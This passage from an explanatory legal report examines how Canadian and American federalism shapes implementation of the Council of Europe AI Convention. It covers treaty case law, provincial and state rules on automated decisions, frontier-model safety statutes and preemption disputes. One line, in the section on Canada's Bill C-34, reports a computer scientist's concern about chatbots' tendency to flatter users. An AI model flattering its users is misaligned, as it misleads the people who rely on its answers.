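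That fear may fit better under the third power, over matters of national concern, which is a branch of the "peace, order and good government" power. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief* (2021) explains that Parliament passed its 2018 carbon pricing act to implement Canada's commitments under the Paris climate agreement. Appeal courts in Saskatchewan and Ontario upheld the act, and Alberta's rejected it. The Supreme Court upheld it six to three. Chief Justice Richard Wagner's majority asked whether the matter was important enough to the whole country to be considered under this power, whether it was distinct from provincial matters, and whether the effect on provincial power was acceptable.

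Two features of the carbon case helped Ottawa. Greenhouse gases cross borders, so one province's inaction harms the others, and the act set a minimum national standard that applied only where a province's own pricing fell short. *Supreme Court of Canada Re-writes the National Concern Test* (Bankes, Leach and Olszynski, 2021) argues that the majority changed the law. The test is still hard to meet. The Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Yes, the Federal Government Can Put a Price on Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2021) notes that courts have recognised few matters of national concern. In 2023 the Supreme Court found the main part of a federal act on assessing large projects unconstitutional.

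"Artificial intelligence" as a whole would probably fail, since it has no clear boundary and reaches almost every provincial subject. The safety of the most advanced models would have a better chance, particularly if federal law set only a minimum standard and gave way to equivalent provincial rules. An international agreement would help. Van Ert concludes from the cases that a treaty can show that a problem is new, that it crosses borders or that provinces can't handle it alone. The AI Convention would be poor evidence, because much of it concerns how each country's public authorities treat people. A treaty on testing the most powerful models would be much more useful to Ottawa.

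Even if Ottawa gained power over dangerous models, provinces would keep their power over how their own services use AI. The Court has divided power over drugs in a similar way. Although it had placed narcotics control under federal power, in 1982 it let British Columbia run a compulsory treatment programme for heroin addiction because treating addicts was a provincial matter.

### What falls to the provinces

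According to *The Single Market Myth* (2026), a paper from the Macdonald-Laurier Institute, a think tank, provinces are mainly responsible for the ordinary regulation of goods, services, labour and professions. Provinces also control property, contracts and compensation for harm under the constitutional heading "property and civil rights", which refers to private legal rights and has little to do with civil liberties. A rule that lets someone sue over a harmful AI decision would therefore usually need a provincial statute or a court ruling based on provincial law.

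Provinces regulate most employment too. Ottawa regulates employment at banks, airlines, telecommunications companies and in a few other industries, which together have roughly 6 per cent of the country's workers, so a federal rule on AI in hiring would cover few workers.

Articles 8, 14, 15 and 16 of the AI Convention, on transparency, remedies, procedural guarantees and risk assessment, apply to provincial hospitals, schools, police forces and benefits offices. Article 26 requires an independent oversight body. The federal government could set one up for its own departments, but could not give it authority over a provincial ministry. To cover provincial bodies, Canada would need the provinces to act or would have to make the Article 33 reservation.

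### The signature and the failed federal act

Canada helped negotiate the AI Convention, and the federal government asked the provinces about it before signing. *Canada mulls signing up to first global treaty on AI* (Hemmadi, 2024) reported in October that Yukon supported signing, while Quebec and Nova Scotia were still analysing the text. British Columbia, New Brunswick and Saskatchewan declined to give a view because of recent or coming elections.

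Foreign minister Mélanie Joly announced on 11 February 2025, during an AI summit in Paris, that Canada had signed the Council of Europe's AI convention. In Global Affairs Canada's *Canada signs the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the government reported that it had "engaged with provinces and territories" and would continue to do so during implementation. It did not claim to have their consent, which Ottawa did not yet need because signing doesn't oblige Canada to carry out the convention.

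By then the federal government had lost the bill that might have carried out part of the convention. It had introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill. The act would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems, and created offences for the most harmful conduct. Its main duties covered AI in international and interprovincial trade, which suggests its drafters had the limits of federal power in mind. It also excluded federal government institutions, so it would not have helped people contest a federal department's decision.

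Critics objected that the government had consulted too little and left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations. Ministers proposed long amendments, but the bill died in committee when Justin Trudeau prorogued Parliament on 6 January 2025. Canada signed the convention five weeks later.

Mark Carney's government, which took office that March, did not bring the act back in its old form. In June 2026 it released an AI strategy and a long-awaited privacy bill (Karadeglija, 2026, *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies*). Opposition Conservatives and independent experts called the 50-page strategy "very short on details" (Global News, 2026, *5 things missing from Canada's AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts*).

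Bill C-34 came the same month and would require companies that run AI chatbots to act "responsibly". The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026) describes measures to reduce harmful content and protocols for conversations about suicide, self-harm or violence. *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation* (Ridder, 2026) quotes a computer scientist who wanted the bill to also address chatbots' tendency to flatter their users. The bill is much narrower than the 2022 act, and its rules on chatbot conversations would not help someone refused a benefit by a provincial office.

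### Provincial laws on automated decisions

Quebec has the strongest rule for such a claimant. Law 25, a 2021 privacy reform whose rules on automated decisions took effect in September 2023, requires a public body to tell people when it has used their personal information to make a decision "based exclusively on automated processing". On request, the body must explain the reasons and the main factors behind the decision. The person can also present their case to a staff member who can review the decision. Private companies have similar duties.

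The word "exclusively" in Quebec's law leaves a large gap. If a caseworker approves the software's recommendation in ten seconds, an agency can argue that a human made the decision. The AI Convention's phrase "substantially informed" would cover many of these cases, so Quebec would probably need to widen its law to fully comply with Article 14.

Ontario's 2024 act on digital security and trust instead allows the province to require public bodies to publish information about their AI systems, manage the risks and have a person oversee them. But the act leaves it to regulations to specify which bodies and systems it covers and what the bodies must do. Ontario's privacy commissioner had asked the legislature to put binding principles in the statute. A separate directive, in effect since December 2024, tells ministries and provincial agencies to assess AI risks and disclose their use of AI. Like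 the Australian state policies, it is an internal government instruction that a claimant would struggle to enforce.

Since January 2026, Ontario has also required private employers with at least 25 workers to disclose in public job advertisements whether they use AI to screen applicants. Alberta's 2025 public-sector privacy act requires notice when public bodies use automated systems to make decisions or recommendations, including when a caseworker follows the software's advice, but it doesn't create a right of appeal.

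### Who could make a provincial benefits agency comply

The province could most easily give claimants a way to contest refusals. A minister could order the agency to review them, or the legislature could create a right of appeal. Many claimants already have one. In Ontario, for example, most people refused social assistance can ask for an internal review and then go to the Social Benefits Tribunal. Using an AI system would not remove that right. It would be harder to find out why the system had marked a claim for refusal, or to challenge a decision under a smaller programme that the tribunal does not cover.

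A claimant without a tribunal could go to the province's superior court. The Supreme Court held in 1981 that a province cannot take away that court's power to correct officials who exceed their legal authority. In 1999 it held that officials must sometimes give written reasons for important decisions, which goes further than the Australian rule. Canadian courts also presume that legislatures mean to respect the country's treaties, and van Ert notes that this gives a treaty some indirect effect even if no statute implements it. If Canada ratified the AI Convention, the claimant could use Article 14 to support a generous reading of an unclear provincial law, but not to override a clear one. If the system discriminated, the claimant could also rely on Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which binds provinces.

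Ottawa's most practical way to put pressure on the provinces is through funding, which it once used to secure almost exactly the right at issue here. Under the Canada Assistance Plan of 1966, Ottawa shared the cost of provincial welfare, and in return each province had to provide by law for appeals against welfare decisions. In 1996, Ottawa replaced the plan with a general transfer that dropped this condition. It could offer new funds on similar terms, but a province could refuse them.

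Such conditions are also hard for a claimant to enforce. Robert Finlay, a welfare recipient in Manitoba, sued the federal government for continuing to pay the province, which he said was breaking the plan's conditions. The Supreme Court let him bring the case in 1986 but ruled against him, five to four, in 1993. He had to ask a court to stop the federal payments, which could have left the province with less money for welfare.

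Parliament could also regulate the company that sold the software, if it sells across provincial borders, and require it to test for bias or document how the system works. That might give the claimant better evidence, but it would not give Parliament control over the agency's procedures. A federal act ordering a provincial benefits office to hear appeals would almost certainly fail in court.

The claimant could also complain to the UN Human Rights Committee if the refusal breached the Covenant, but the province would decide whether to change anything, as Quebec did after *Ballantyne* and Ontario after *Waldman*.

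## The United States, where a treaty can bind the states but often does not

The American Constitution makes treaties part of national law, whereas ratifying a treaty adds nothing to the powers of Canada's Parliament. The Supremacy Clause, in Article VI, lists treaties made "under the Authority of the United States" alongside the Constitution and federal statutes as the supreme law of the land, and state judges must follow them even when state law conflicts with them. Hollis (2006), in *Executive Federalism*, counts only three express rules on treaties in the Constitution: the federal government makes them, federal courts can hear cases about them, and they prevail over state law.

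An AI treaty could therefore override the law of all fifty states. Most treaties that touch on state matters have not done so, mainly because presidents and the Senate did not want them to.

### Missouri v. Holland, step by step

In 1913 Congress limited the hunting of migratory birds, and two federal trial courts held that it had no power to do so. The United States then made a treaty with Great Britain, which handled Canada's foreign relations, to protect birds that migrate between the United States and Canada. Congress passed a new act in 1918 to carry out the treaty. Missouri sued to stop a federal game warden from enforcing it, arguing that the state owned the birds within its borders and that Congress could not use a treaty to gain a power it lacked.

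The state lost by seven votes to two in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Missouri v. Holland* (1920). Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's argument runs as follows:

1. The Tenth Amendment reserves to the states only the powers that the Constitution does not give to the United States, and Article II expressly gives the United States the power to make treaties.
2. Article VI makes treaties supreme over state law.
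3. Congress may pass laws "necessary and proper" to carry out federal powers, so if a treaty is valid, a statute that carries it out is valid too.
4. A treaty may deal with subjects on which Congress could not legislate alone. Article VI requires statutes to be made "in pursuance" of the Constitution, but requires only that treaties be made under the authority of the United States.
5. This treaty broke no express prohibition in the Constitution, and it protected a national interest that the states could not protect separately.

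Holmes added that the treaty power has limits but did not define them. In 1957 the Court enforced one when it held that an international agreement could not take away an American civilian's right to a jury trial.

Missouri replied that the framers wrote "under the Authority of the United States" in Article VI to keep in force the treaties that the country had made before the Constitution. If so, the phrase does not free later treaties from the Constitution's limits on federal power. Missouri also warned that the president and Senate could use treaties to control state elections, quarantine and internal trade. Lord Atkin had the same worry in Canada's labour conventions case, as did Harry Gibbs in the Tasmanian dam case.

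Vázquez (2008), in *Missouri v. Holland's Second Holding*, distinguishes the proposition that a treaty may reach beyond Congress's listed powers from the proposition that Congress may then pass a statute on the treaty's subject. Readers of *Missouri v. Holland* tend to conflate the two. A court could accept the first and reject the second, which would leave the United States in roughly Canada's position, able to make promises that only its states could carry out.

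### What Bond changed

In 2006 Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her closest friend was pregnant by Bond's husband. Bond went to the friend's home at least 24 times and spread toxic chemicals on her car door, mailbox and doorknob. The friend spotted the chemicals every time but one, when she slightly burned her thumb. Local police took no action. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the 1998 act that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, and she argued that the Constitution left such crimes to Pennsylvania.

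In *Bond v. United States* (2014), all nine Supreme Court justices ruled in Bond's favour, but six of them avoided the constitutional question. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that courts should not read a federal statute as covering purely local crimes unless Congress clearly meant it to, and he found no clear sign of that in the 1998 act. He also noted that the treaty left each country free to enforce it at the federal or state level.

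The other three justices, Clarence Thomas, Antonin Scalia and Samuel Alito, would have gone further. According to *Bond v. United States and Congress's Role in Implementing Treaties*, all three would have had courts enforce limits on what a treaty may cover, and Scalia and Thomas would also have narrowed Congress's power to carry treaties out. Scalia argued that Congress's constitutional power to pass laws that help the president make treaties, such as laws paying for negotiators, does not extend to carrying out a finished treaty.

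*Holland* is still law, but after *Bond*, a statute implementing an AI treaty would have to say explicitly that it covers matters the states normally handle. Warshawsky (2024), in *Federalism Constraints on the Treaty Power*, found that since 2000 the Court had cited *Holland* in only five majority opinions and one dissent, while more than a thousand law review articles had cited it.

Overruling *Holland* would damage AI law less than the amount of scholarship on the case suggests. Congress can regulate commerce between the states without any treaty, and nearly every commercial AI system crosses state lines. The Court did not consider the commerce power in *Bond* because the prosecutors had given up that argument, as the Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* (2014) points out. *Holland* matters most where the commerce power is weakest, such as in how a state government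 treats people who apply to it for help.

### Washington may not give the states orders

Even where Congress has power over a subject, it may not make state governments run its programs. A 1993 federal law required local police chiefs to check the backgrounds of handgun buyers until a national system was ready, and two sheriffs sued. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that Washington cannot make the states "enact or administer a federal regulatory program". Lawyers call this the anti-commandeering rule.

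In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) the Court applied the rule to prohibitions. A 1992 federal law barred states from authorising sports betting, which New Jersey wanted to allow. The Court held that forbidding a legislature to pass a law is an order to the legislature, just as requiring it to pass one is. According to Teaching American History's annotated edition of *Printz v. United States*, a number of states then legalised sports betting.

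Congress has several ways around the rule. It can regulate people and companies directly, and its law then displaces conflicting state law. It can pay states to cooperate. It can also pass a law that binds states and private businesses alike when both do the same thing. In 2000 the Court upheld a law of that kind, which restricted the sale of drivers' personal information by state licensing offices and private companies. Article VI also expressly requires state judges to apply valid federal law.

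The Supreme Court has never decided whether a treaty lifts the anti-commandeering rule. Some treaties clearly depend on work by local officials. The Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, for example, requires the police to tell arrested foreigners that they may contact their consulate, and state and local officers make most arrests in the United States. If Congress could not require those officers to give the notice, the country would depend on their goodwill to keep its promise. *Holland* also supports a textual argument for exempting treaties from the rule. In *Printz* the Court reasoned that the Supremacy Clause protects only statutes made in pursuance of the Constitution, and Holmes thought that phrase did not apply to treaties.

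However, *Holland* did not involve an order to Missouri. Holmes noted that federal officers would carry out the bird treaty, and the state's own officials could ignore it. His argument concerned which subjects a treaty may cover, whereas *Printz* concerns whether the federal government can order state officials to carry out federal law. A majority that thought the Constitution protects state governments from such orders would probably not let the president and two-thirds of the Senate remove that protection by treaty, though this is a guess about how a case would be decided today.

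### The consular cases

Disputes under the consular convention have also tested what happens when a state breaks a treaty and the federal government wants, or at least needs, the state to remedy the breach.

In 1982, Arizona police arrested two German brothers, Karl and Walter LaGrand, after an attempted bank robbery in which the bank manager died. Nobody told them they could contact the German consulate, which learned of the case from the brothers in 1992. By then it was too late to raise this in court, because American courts generally refuse to hear claims that a defendant did not make at the proper time. Arizona executed Karl on 24 February 1999. Germany took the case to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between countries. On 3 March the ICJ ordered the United States to take all measures at its disposal to keep Walter alive while it considered the case,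 but Arizona executed him that day.

Washington had sent the International Court of Justice's order to Arizona's governor without comment. In the *LaGrand Case* (2001), the court found that the government could have done more even in the time available, noting that Arizona's own clemency board had recommended a delay. It held that the United States had breached both the consular convention and the order, and ruled for the first time that such orders are binding.

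A similar case from Virginia the year before had ended the same way. The Secretary of State asked the governor to postpone the execution of Angel Breard, a Paraguayan, and the governor refused. The federal government told the Supreme Court that its own powers over state criminal justice might amount to "only persuasion". Emery quotes the general counsel to George W. Bush, then governor of Texas, saying in 1997 that the state "is not a signatory" to the consular convention. No state is a signatory to any treaty of this kind, but Article VI still binds state judges to follow treaties.

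Mexico brought the largest case, *Avena*, on behalf of its citizens on death row. In 2004 the ICJ found that the United States had violated the rights of 51 of them and must provide "review and reconsideration" of their convictions and sentences, by means of its own choosing. Oklahoma's governor commuted one of the prisoners' death sentences to life imprisonment after a State Department lawyer wrote to him. Texas would not reopen the case of José Medellín, who had taken part in the rape and murder of two teenage girls in Houston. In February 2005 Bush, by now president, directed state courts to give effect to the ICJ's decision. A week later his government withdrew from the agreement that let the ICJ hear such disputes.

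Medellín relied on both the ICJ judgment and the president's directive. The Supreme Court rejected his claim by six votes to three in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). Everyone agreed that the judgment bound the United States internationally, but Chief Justice Roberts held that a treaty works as domestic law only if Congress passes a statute or the treaty itself shows that it is self-executing. Under the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with ICJ judgments, which he read as a promise of future action by governments. The Charter's only remedy for non-compliance is an appeal to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto, and he took this as further evidence that ICJ judgments were not meant to be directly enforceable in domestic courts.

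The president could not turn a non-self-executing treaty into domestic law on his own. Roberts wrote that doing so is lawmaking, which the Constitution assigns to Congress. The federal executive had claimed in 1998 that it could only persuade the states, and in 2005 that it could direct their courts. The 2008 decision was closer to the 1998 position.

Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with the result but wrote that Texas had a duty too, because its failure to give consular notice had put the country in breach and compliance would require little of it. Texas executed Medellín on 5 August 2008, despite a new ICJ order. The ICJ unanimously found that the execution was another breach. Its press release, *Request for Interpretation of the Judgment of 31 March 2004* (2009), records its view that domestic law "cannot relieve" the United States of its obligation.

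The two courts' rulings were consistent. The ICJ acknowledged that its judgment did not require American courts to apply it directly. The United States had to provide the reviews but could choose how, and the Supreme Court had indicated that a statute would work. In 2008 and 2011, members of Congress introduced bills to do this, but neither passed.

### Four forms an AI agreement could take

An American president can commit the country in several ways, which differ in how many votes they need and how they affect state law.

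| Form | Whose approval it needs | What it can cover | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators present | Under *Holland*, possibly subjects beyond Congress's own powers | Overrides conflicting state law if self-executing; otherwise only a statute can do that |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Majorities in both houses, and usually 60 senators to end debate | Only subjects within Congress's powers | The same as any federal statute |
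| Sole executive agreement | The president alone | Matters within the president's own powers | Narrow; the Court has upheld it mainly in settling claims against foreign governments |
| Political pledge | Nobody | Anything | None |

Congress approved the USMCA as a congressional-executive agreement, a form that suits trade because trade falls squarely within Congress's powers. Oona Hathaway, a law professor who would like such agreements to replace most treaties, accepts that they cannot let Congress exceed those powers. *Missouri v. Holland and Treaties' End* (2008), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, replies that this limit would matter more often than she acknowledges, especially in human rights, and gives the example of the family law in the UN convention on children's rights.

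Sole executive agreements are easy to make and hard to use against a state. In *Medellín* the Bush administration argued that the president's power to settle disputes with foreign governments was enough to override Texas's rules. The Court answered that the earlier cases concerned money claims between Americans and foreign governments, a practice more than 200 years old that Congress had long accepted. It knew of no president who had ever ordered state courts to reopen criminal cases. A president who signed an AI agreement alone and then told the states to obey it would face the same answer. (Whether a president's foreign policy can displace state law without any agreement is a separate dispute.)

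Curtis Bradley, in *The Treaty Power and American Federalism*, counts hundreds of international commitments that presidents made with the Senate's consent and thousands that they made in easier forms without it.

None of these forms is permanent in domestic law. As Roberts noted in *Medellín*, a later act of Congress prevails over an earlier treaty in American courts, though the United States remains bound internationally. If the Senate approved an AI treaty that gave people a right to an explanation, a later Congress could abolish that right by ordinary statute and leave the United States in breach.

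### Why Washington still asks for federal clauses

Congress could regulate most AI companies under its commerce power, yet American negotiators keep asking for clauses that protect the states. Duncan Hollis attributes this to the president rather than the courts. Scholars had argued for years about whether the Supreme Court would overrule *Holland*. In Opinio Juris' *Executive Federalism aka Semi Shameless Self Promotion* (2006), which summarises his article, Hollis argues that the Court was unlikely to revisit the case and that the executive had meanwhile set its own limits on what it would ask of the states, a practice he calls "executive federalism". Six justices later declined to reconsider *Holland* in *Bond*, as he had expected.

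The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime is an example of this practice. According to the Secretary of State's explanation, reproduced in the U.S. Senate's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2003), the convention's federal clause was meant to let the United States comply using existing federal law. The United States planned to meet its duty to recommend the convention to the states through an "outreach effort".

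The United States ratified the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime on 29 September 2006. Its reservation, as reproduced by WIPO, is a single sentence that reserves the right to take on its Chapter II duties "consistent with its fundamental principles of federalism", without naming any state or crime. In *Council of Europe Convention on Cybercrime* (2005), the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations had accepted the reservation and concluded that the country needed no new legislation.

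Congress could probably have closed the small gap in federal criminal law. In 2008 it widened the main federal computer crime law to cover any computer that affects interstate commerce, including many that are not online. The reservation protected an existing division of labour between federal and state prosecutors more than it protected a constitutional boundary.

The commerce power does not remove the reasons for a federal clause, because a president may be unable to get the necessary legislation through Congress. A treaty that needs only existing law is much easier to ratify. The Senate's two-thirds rule is another reason for caution, since 34 senators can block a treaty and many of them will listen to their governors. The memory of the Bricker Amendment may also contribute to this caution. It was a proposed constitutional amendment to limit the effect of treaties on the states, and a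 version of it fell one vote short in the Senate in 1954. *Printz* is also a constitutional obstacle to duties that fall on state agencies themselves.

Hollis thinks the practice has kept the United States out of some treaties, weakened its position in negotiating others, and made it harder to tell whether the country is complying. Hollis also thinks it lets the executive define the states' rights in treaty matters with little say from Congress or the courts. Emery proposes that the federal government borrow a remedy from Australia by consulting the states before ratifying and then accepting the whole treaty without a federalism reservation. Consultation would help, but Australia's experience gives little reason to set up a formal body for it, since its Treaties Council has met only once.

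### What this means for the AI Convention

The United States signed the Council of Europe's AI Convention under President Joe Biden but has not ratified it. To join, a president would ordinarily ask the Senate for its consent. If existing law is enough to comply, the president can join more quickly by executive agreement, as the United States did in 2013 with the Minamata Convention, a treaty on mercury pollution.

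To use this shortcut for the AI Convention, a government would need the Article 33 reservation, which would limit its main duties to federal offices and to whatever private conduct federal law should address. It could cite some existing rules, such as an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office that told federal agencies to offer remedies or appeals to people affected by their "high-impact" AI systems. Article 26 would be harder to satisfy, because the federal government has no general data protection authority that could serve as the independent overseer. Senators might also object to losing their vote on a human rights treaty.

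Under the US Constitution, the reservation would have a firm basis for state agencies but a weak one for companies. The anti-commandeering rule is a fundamental principle of the relationship between Washington and the states, so the United States could truthfully say that it cannot order a state welfare office to adopt the convention's standards. It could not say the same about a developer that sells AI systems nationwide, because Congress can regulate that company.

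Without the reservation, the United States would have trouble complying with the convention in every state. The convention's call for each party to "adopt or maintain" measures is worded much like the Charter's "undertakes to comply". After *Medellín*, an American court would almost certainly hold that Article 14 is not self-executing, even without a Senate declaration to that effect. Congress would have to legislate, and it could not simply order state agencies to create appeals.

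### A refused claimant in an American state

An American claimant may need the treaty less than a Canadian or Australian one. In 1970 the Supreme Court held that New York had to offer welfare recipients a hearing before stopping their payments, because the Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to take property without due process of law. The same rule applies to decisions made with AI. In 2016 a federal judge in Idaho relied on it in ruling against the state's Medicaid programme, which had been cutting the care budgets of people with disabilities with a formula that the state could not justify.

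Congress has also used funding conditions to secure appeal rights for many claimants. States that accept federal money for Medicaid or food assistance must offer a hearing to people they refuse. But in 2012 the Supreme Court held that Congress could not threaten to take away all of a state's existing Medicaid funding to make the state expand the programme, and a 2025 ruling made it harder for patients to sue over breaches of Medicaid's conditions.

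The gap is in programmes that a state funds on its own, such as emergency rent grants. A state agency could use an AI system to refuse such a grant without giving reasons or hearing an appeal. The gap is widest for first-time applicants, because the Supreme Court has never settled whether they have the same constitutional right to a hearing as people who already receive a benefit.

If the United States had ratified the AI Convention with the Article 33 reservation, the state could decline to act on it. Without the reservation, the state's refusal could put the United States in breach, but the claimant still could not enforce Article 14 in an American court.

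Congress could do more for the claimant than the treaty would. It could offer the state money on condition that the state hears appeals. It could also require anyone, public or private, who uses AI to decide on housing or financial help to explain a refusal and let a person review it. A state would probably challenge that law, arguing that only governments pay out public grants and that the law is therefore a disguised order to the states. The quickest remedy would be for the state's governor to tell the agency to hear the appeal, which the governor can do without anyone's permission.

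## State AI laws and the dispute over federal preemption

By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a general law on AI safety, but many states had passed AI laws. Some apply to the few companies that train the most powerful models, and others to anyone who uses AI to make decisions about jobs, loans or housing. The Trump administration has tried since 2025 to get rid of many of these laws, and members of Congress have argued about which of them a federal law should replace.

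### Laws on the most powerful models

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow much the same template. They cover frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The table draws partly on a comparison in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

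| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

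Illinois is the first state to require audits, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The auditor checks whether the developer is complying, a narrower task than judging whether a model is safe. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. It gives private people no right to sue, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

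The penalties are small for companies of this size. Even for the smallest company that owes the full set of duties, a $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, though a state could try to count several violations at once. The laws probably work more through publicity, since a company must state publicly what it will do and risks embarrassment as well as a fine if it does something else.

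### Laws on how people use AI

Texas's 2025 act, which came into force on 1 January 2026, has no threshold for revenue or computing power. It forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system with the intent to encourage self-harm or crime, discriminate unlawfully, infringe constitutional rights or produce child sexual abuse material. Intent is hard to prove, and an employer does not break the act merely because its hiring software rejects more women than men.

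The Texas attorney general must give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing. Penalties then range from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the company could have corrected, and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one it could not have corrected. State agencies must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and may not use AI to give people social scores. In Texas, the refused claimant in the benefits example might learn that the agency's chatbot was not a person, but the act would not give the claimant a right to appeal.

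Colorado's 2024 act would have done more for people in the claimant's position. It required developers and users of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination (unlawful unequal treatment or effects). Companies would have had to assess their systems' impact, explain decisions that went against someone, and offer an appeal to a human where feasible. The legislature postponed the act's effective date from February 2026 to 30 June 2026.

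Colorado's original AI law never took effect. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. According to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It applies when automated tools "materially influence" an important decision about someone, such as whether to hire them. CFO Dive reports that if the decision goes against the person, an employer must describe the tool's role within 30 days. Enterprise DNA, a data training company, says the new law keeps a right of appeal.

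The phrase "materially influence" covers decisions in which a manager simply approves the software's recommendation, while Quebec's rule does not. But the law is aimed at people doing business in the state, and it is unclear whether a state benefits office would count.

Other state laws are much narrower. A 2026 Connecticut law requires employers giving notice of mass layoffs to tell the state's labour department whether their use of AI is a reason. People who complain about a patchwork of state AI laws may mean all of these laws or only the three on frontier models, and their argument is much stronger for some laws than for others.

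### How federal law displaces state law

Courts recognise several forms of preemption:

- **Express preemption** happens when Congress writes into a statute that states may not make certain laws. A 1978 act on airlines, for example, bars state laws "relating to" fares, routes or services, and in 1992 the Supreme Court relied on it to stop states from policing how airlines advertise their fares.
- **Conflict preemption** applies when nobody could obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs what Congress or a federal agency set out to achieve. A stricter state rule often survives, because a company can obey both laws by meeting the stricter one. But in 2000 the Supreme Court blocked a lawsuit against Honda over a car without an airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among safety devices.
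- **Field preemption** applies when federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves states no room. States cannot set radiation safety standards for nuclear power stations. In 1983 the Supreme Court nevertheless let California refuse to license new ones on economic grounds.

Congress has passed so little law on AI that state laws have almost no federal statutes to conflict with, and federal law does not occupy the field. Opponents of the state laws therefore need either a new federal statute that expressly preempts them or some other constitutional objection.

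One objection to state AI laws rests on the dormant Commerce Clause. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states, and courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses, even where Congress has not legislated. Courts can also strike down a law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike if its burden on interstate trade clearly outweighs its local benefits, but challengers rarely win on that ground.

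The Supreme Court made such a challenge harder in 2023, when it upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs bred in tightly confined conditions. Almost all the pork sold in California came from other states, so the ban affected farmers who could not vote there. The justices rejected the argument that state laws with this kind of effect are almost always unconstitutional. SB 53 applies equally to developers inside and outside California and mostly requires them to produce documents, so it looks easier to defend than the pork law. A state that required a model to be trained differently would face a more serious challenge, since the developer would have to make the change for all its customers or build a separate model for that state.

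An executive order cannot by itself displace state law, because a president's instructions to federal officials are not among the laws that Article VI makes supreme. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly about President Bush's directive in *Medellín*. Federal agencies can preempt state law by regulation, but only within powers that Congress has given them. The Court held in 1986 that a federal agency could not override the states on telephone regulation just because it thought that was good policy.

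### From the moratorium to the Colorado lawsuit

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The ban covered any law that would "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, with some exceptions. This included laws letting people appeal AI decisions as well as laws on frontier models, and the bill put no federal rules in their place. Senators tried a five-year compromise, which collapsed. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

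A bare moratorium might also have violated the anti-commandeering rule, though no court had to decide the question. Under *Murphy*, a preemption clause must in substance regulate private parties, not just give orders to state legislatures. The moratorium's supporters could have answered that it gave AI companies a federal right to operate free of state rules, as the Court said the Airline Deregulation Act did for airlines.

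House Republican leaders tried again in November 2025. They considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill, and President Trump supported the idea on social media (Alvarez (2025), *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*). This attempt failed too, and on 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365.

The order did not declare any state law void. It told federal officials to use the tools they already had:

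- The Justice Department was to set up a task force to sue states.
- The Commerce Department was to identify burdensome state laws and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them.
- The communications and consumer protection regulators were to look for grounds to preempt state laws under existing statutes.
- White House advisers were to draft a preemption bill for Congress, which would leave alone state laws on child safety and on state governments' own use of AI.

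Attorney General Pam Bondi set up the task force on 9 January 2026. Her memorandum, the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), makes it the task force's "sole responsibility" to challenge state laws inconsistent with the president's policy. It lists three grounds: that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is "otherwise unlawful". After the pork case, the commerce ground is weak against laws that treat all developers alike. The preemption ground depends on federal regulations that mostly do not exist. The third ground includes free speech and equal protection claims, which might succeed against particular laws but would not invalidate state AI regulation as a whole.

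In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block Colorado's 2024 act, and the Justice Department joined the suit. According to Enterprise DNA, the department argued that the act conflicted with federal authority and constitutional limits. The legislature replaced the act within weeks, before any court had decided whether it was constitutional. The suit was still pending when Polis signed the new law, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that the suit could delay the replacement too.

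The federal lawsuit was only part of the reason for Colorado's retreat, though the administration could count the outcome as a success. Colorado had postponed the act in 2025, before the executive order, and the law firm Lowenstein Sandler mentions "significant industry criticism" alongside the federal challenge. The threat of being sued may have hastened a retreat already under way, but it did not stop other states from legislating. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act about a week after Trump's order, and Illinois passed a stricter law the following summer.

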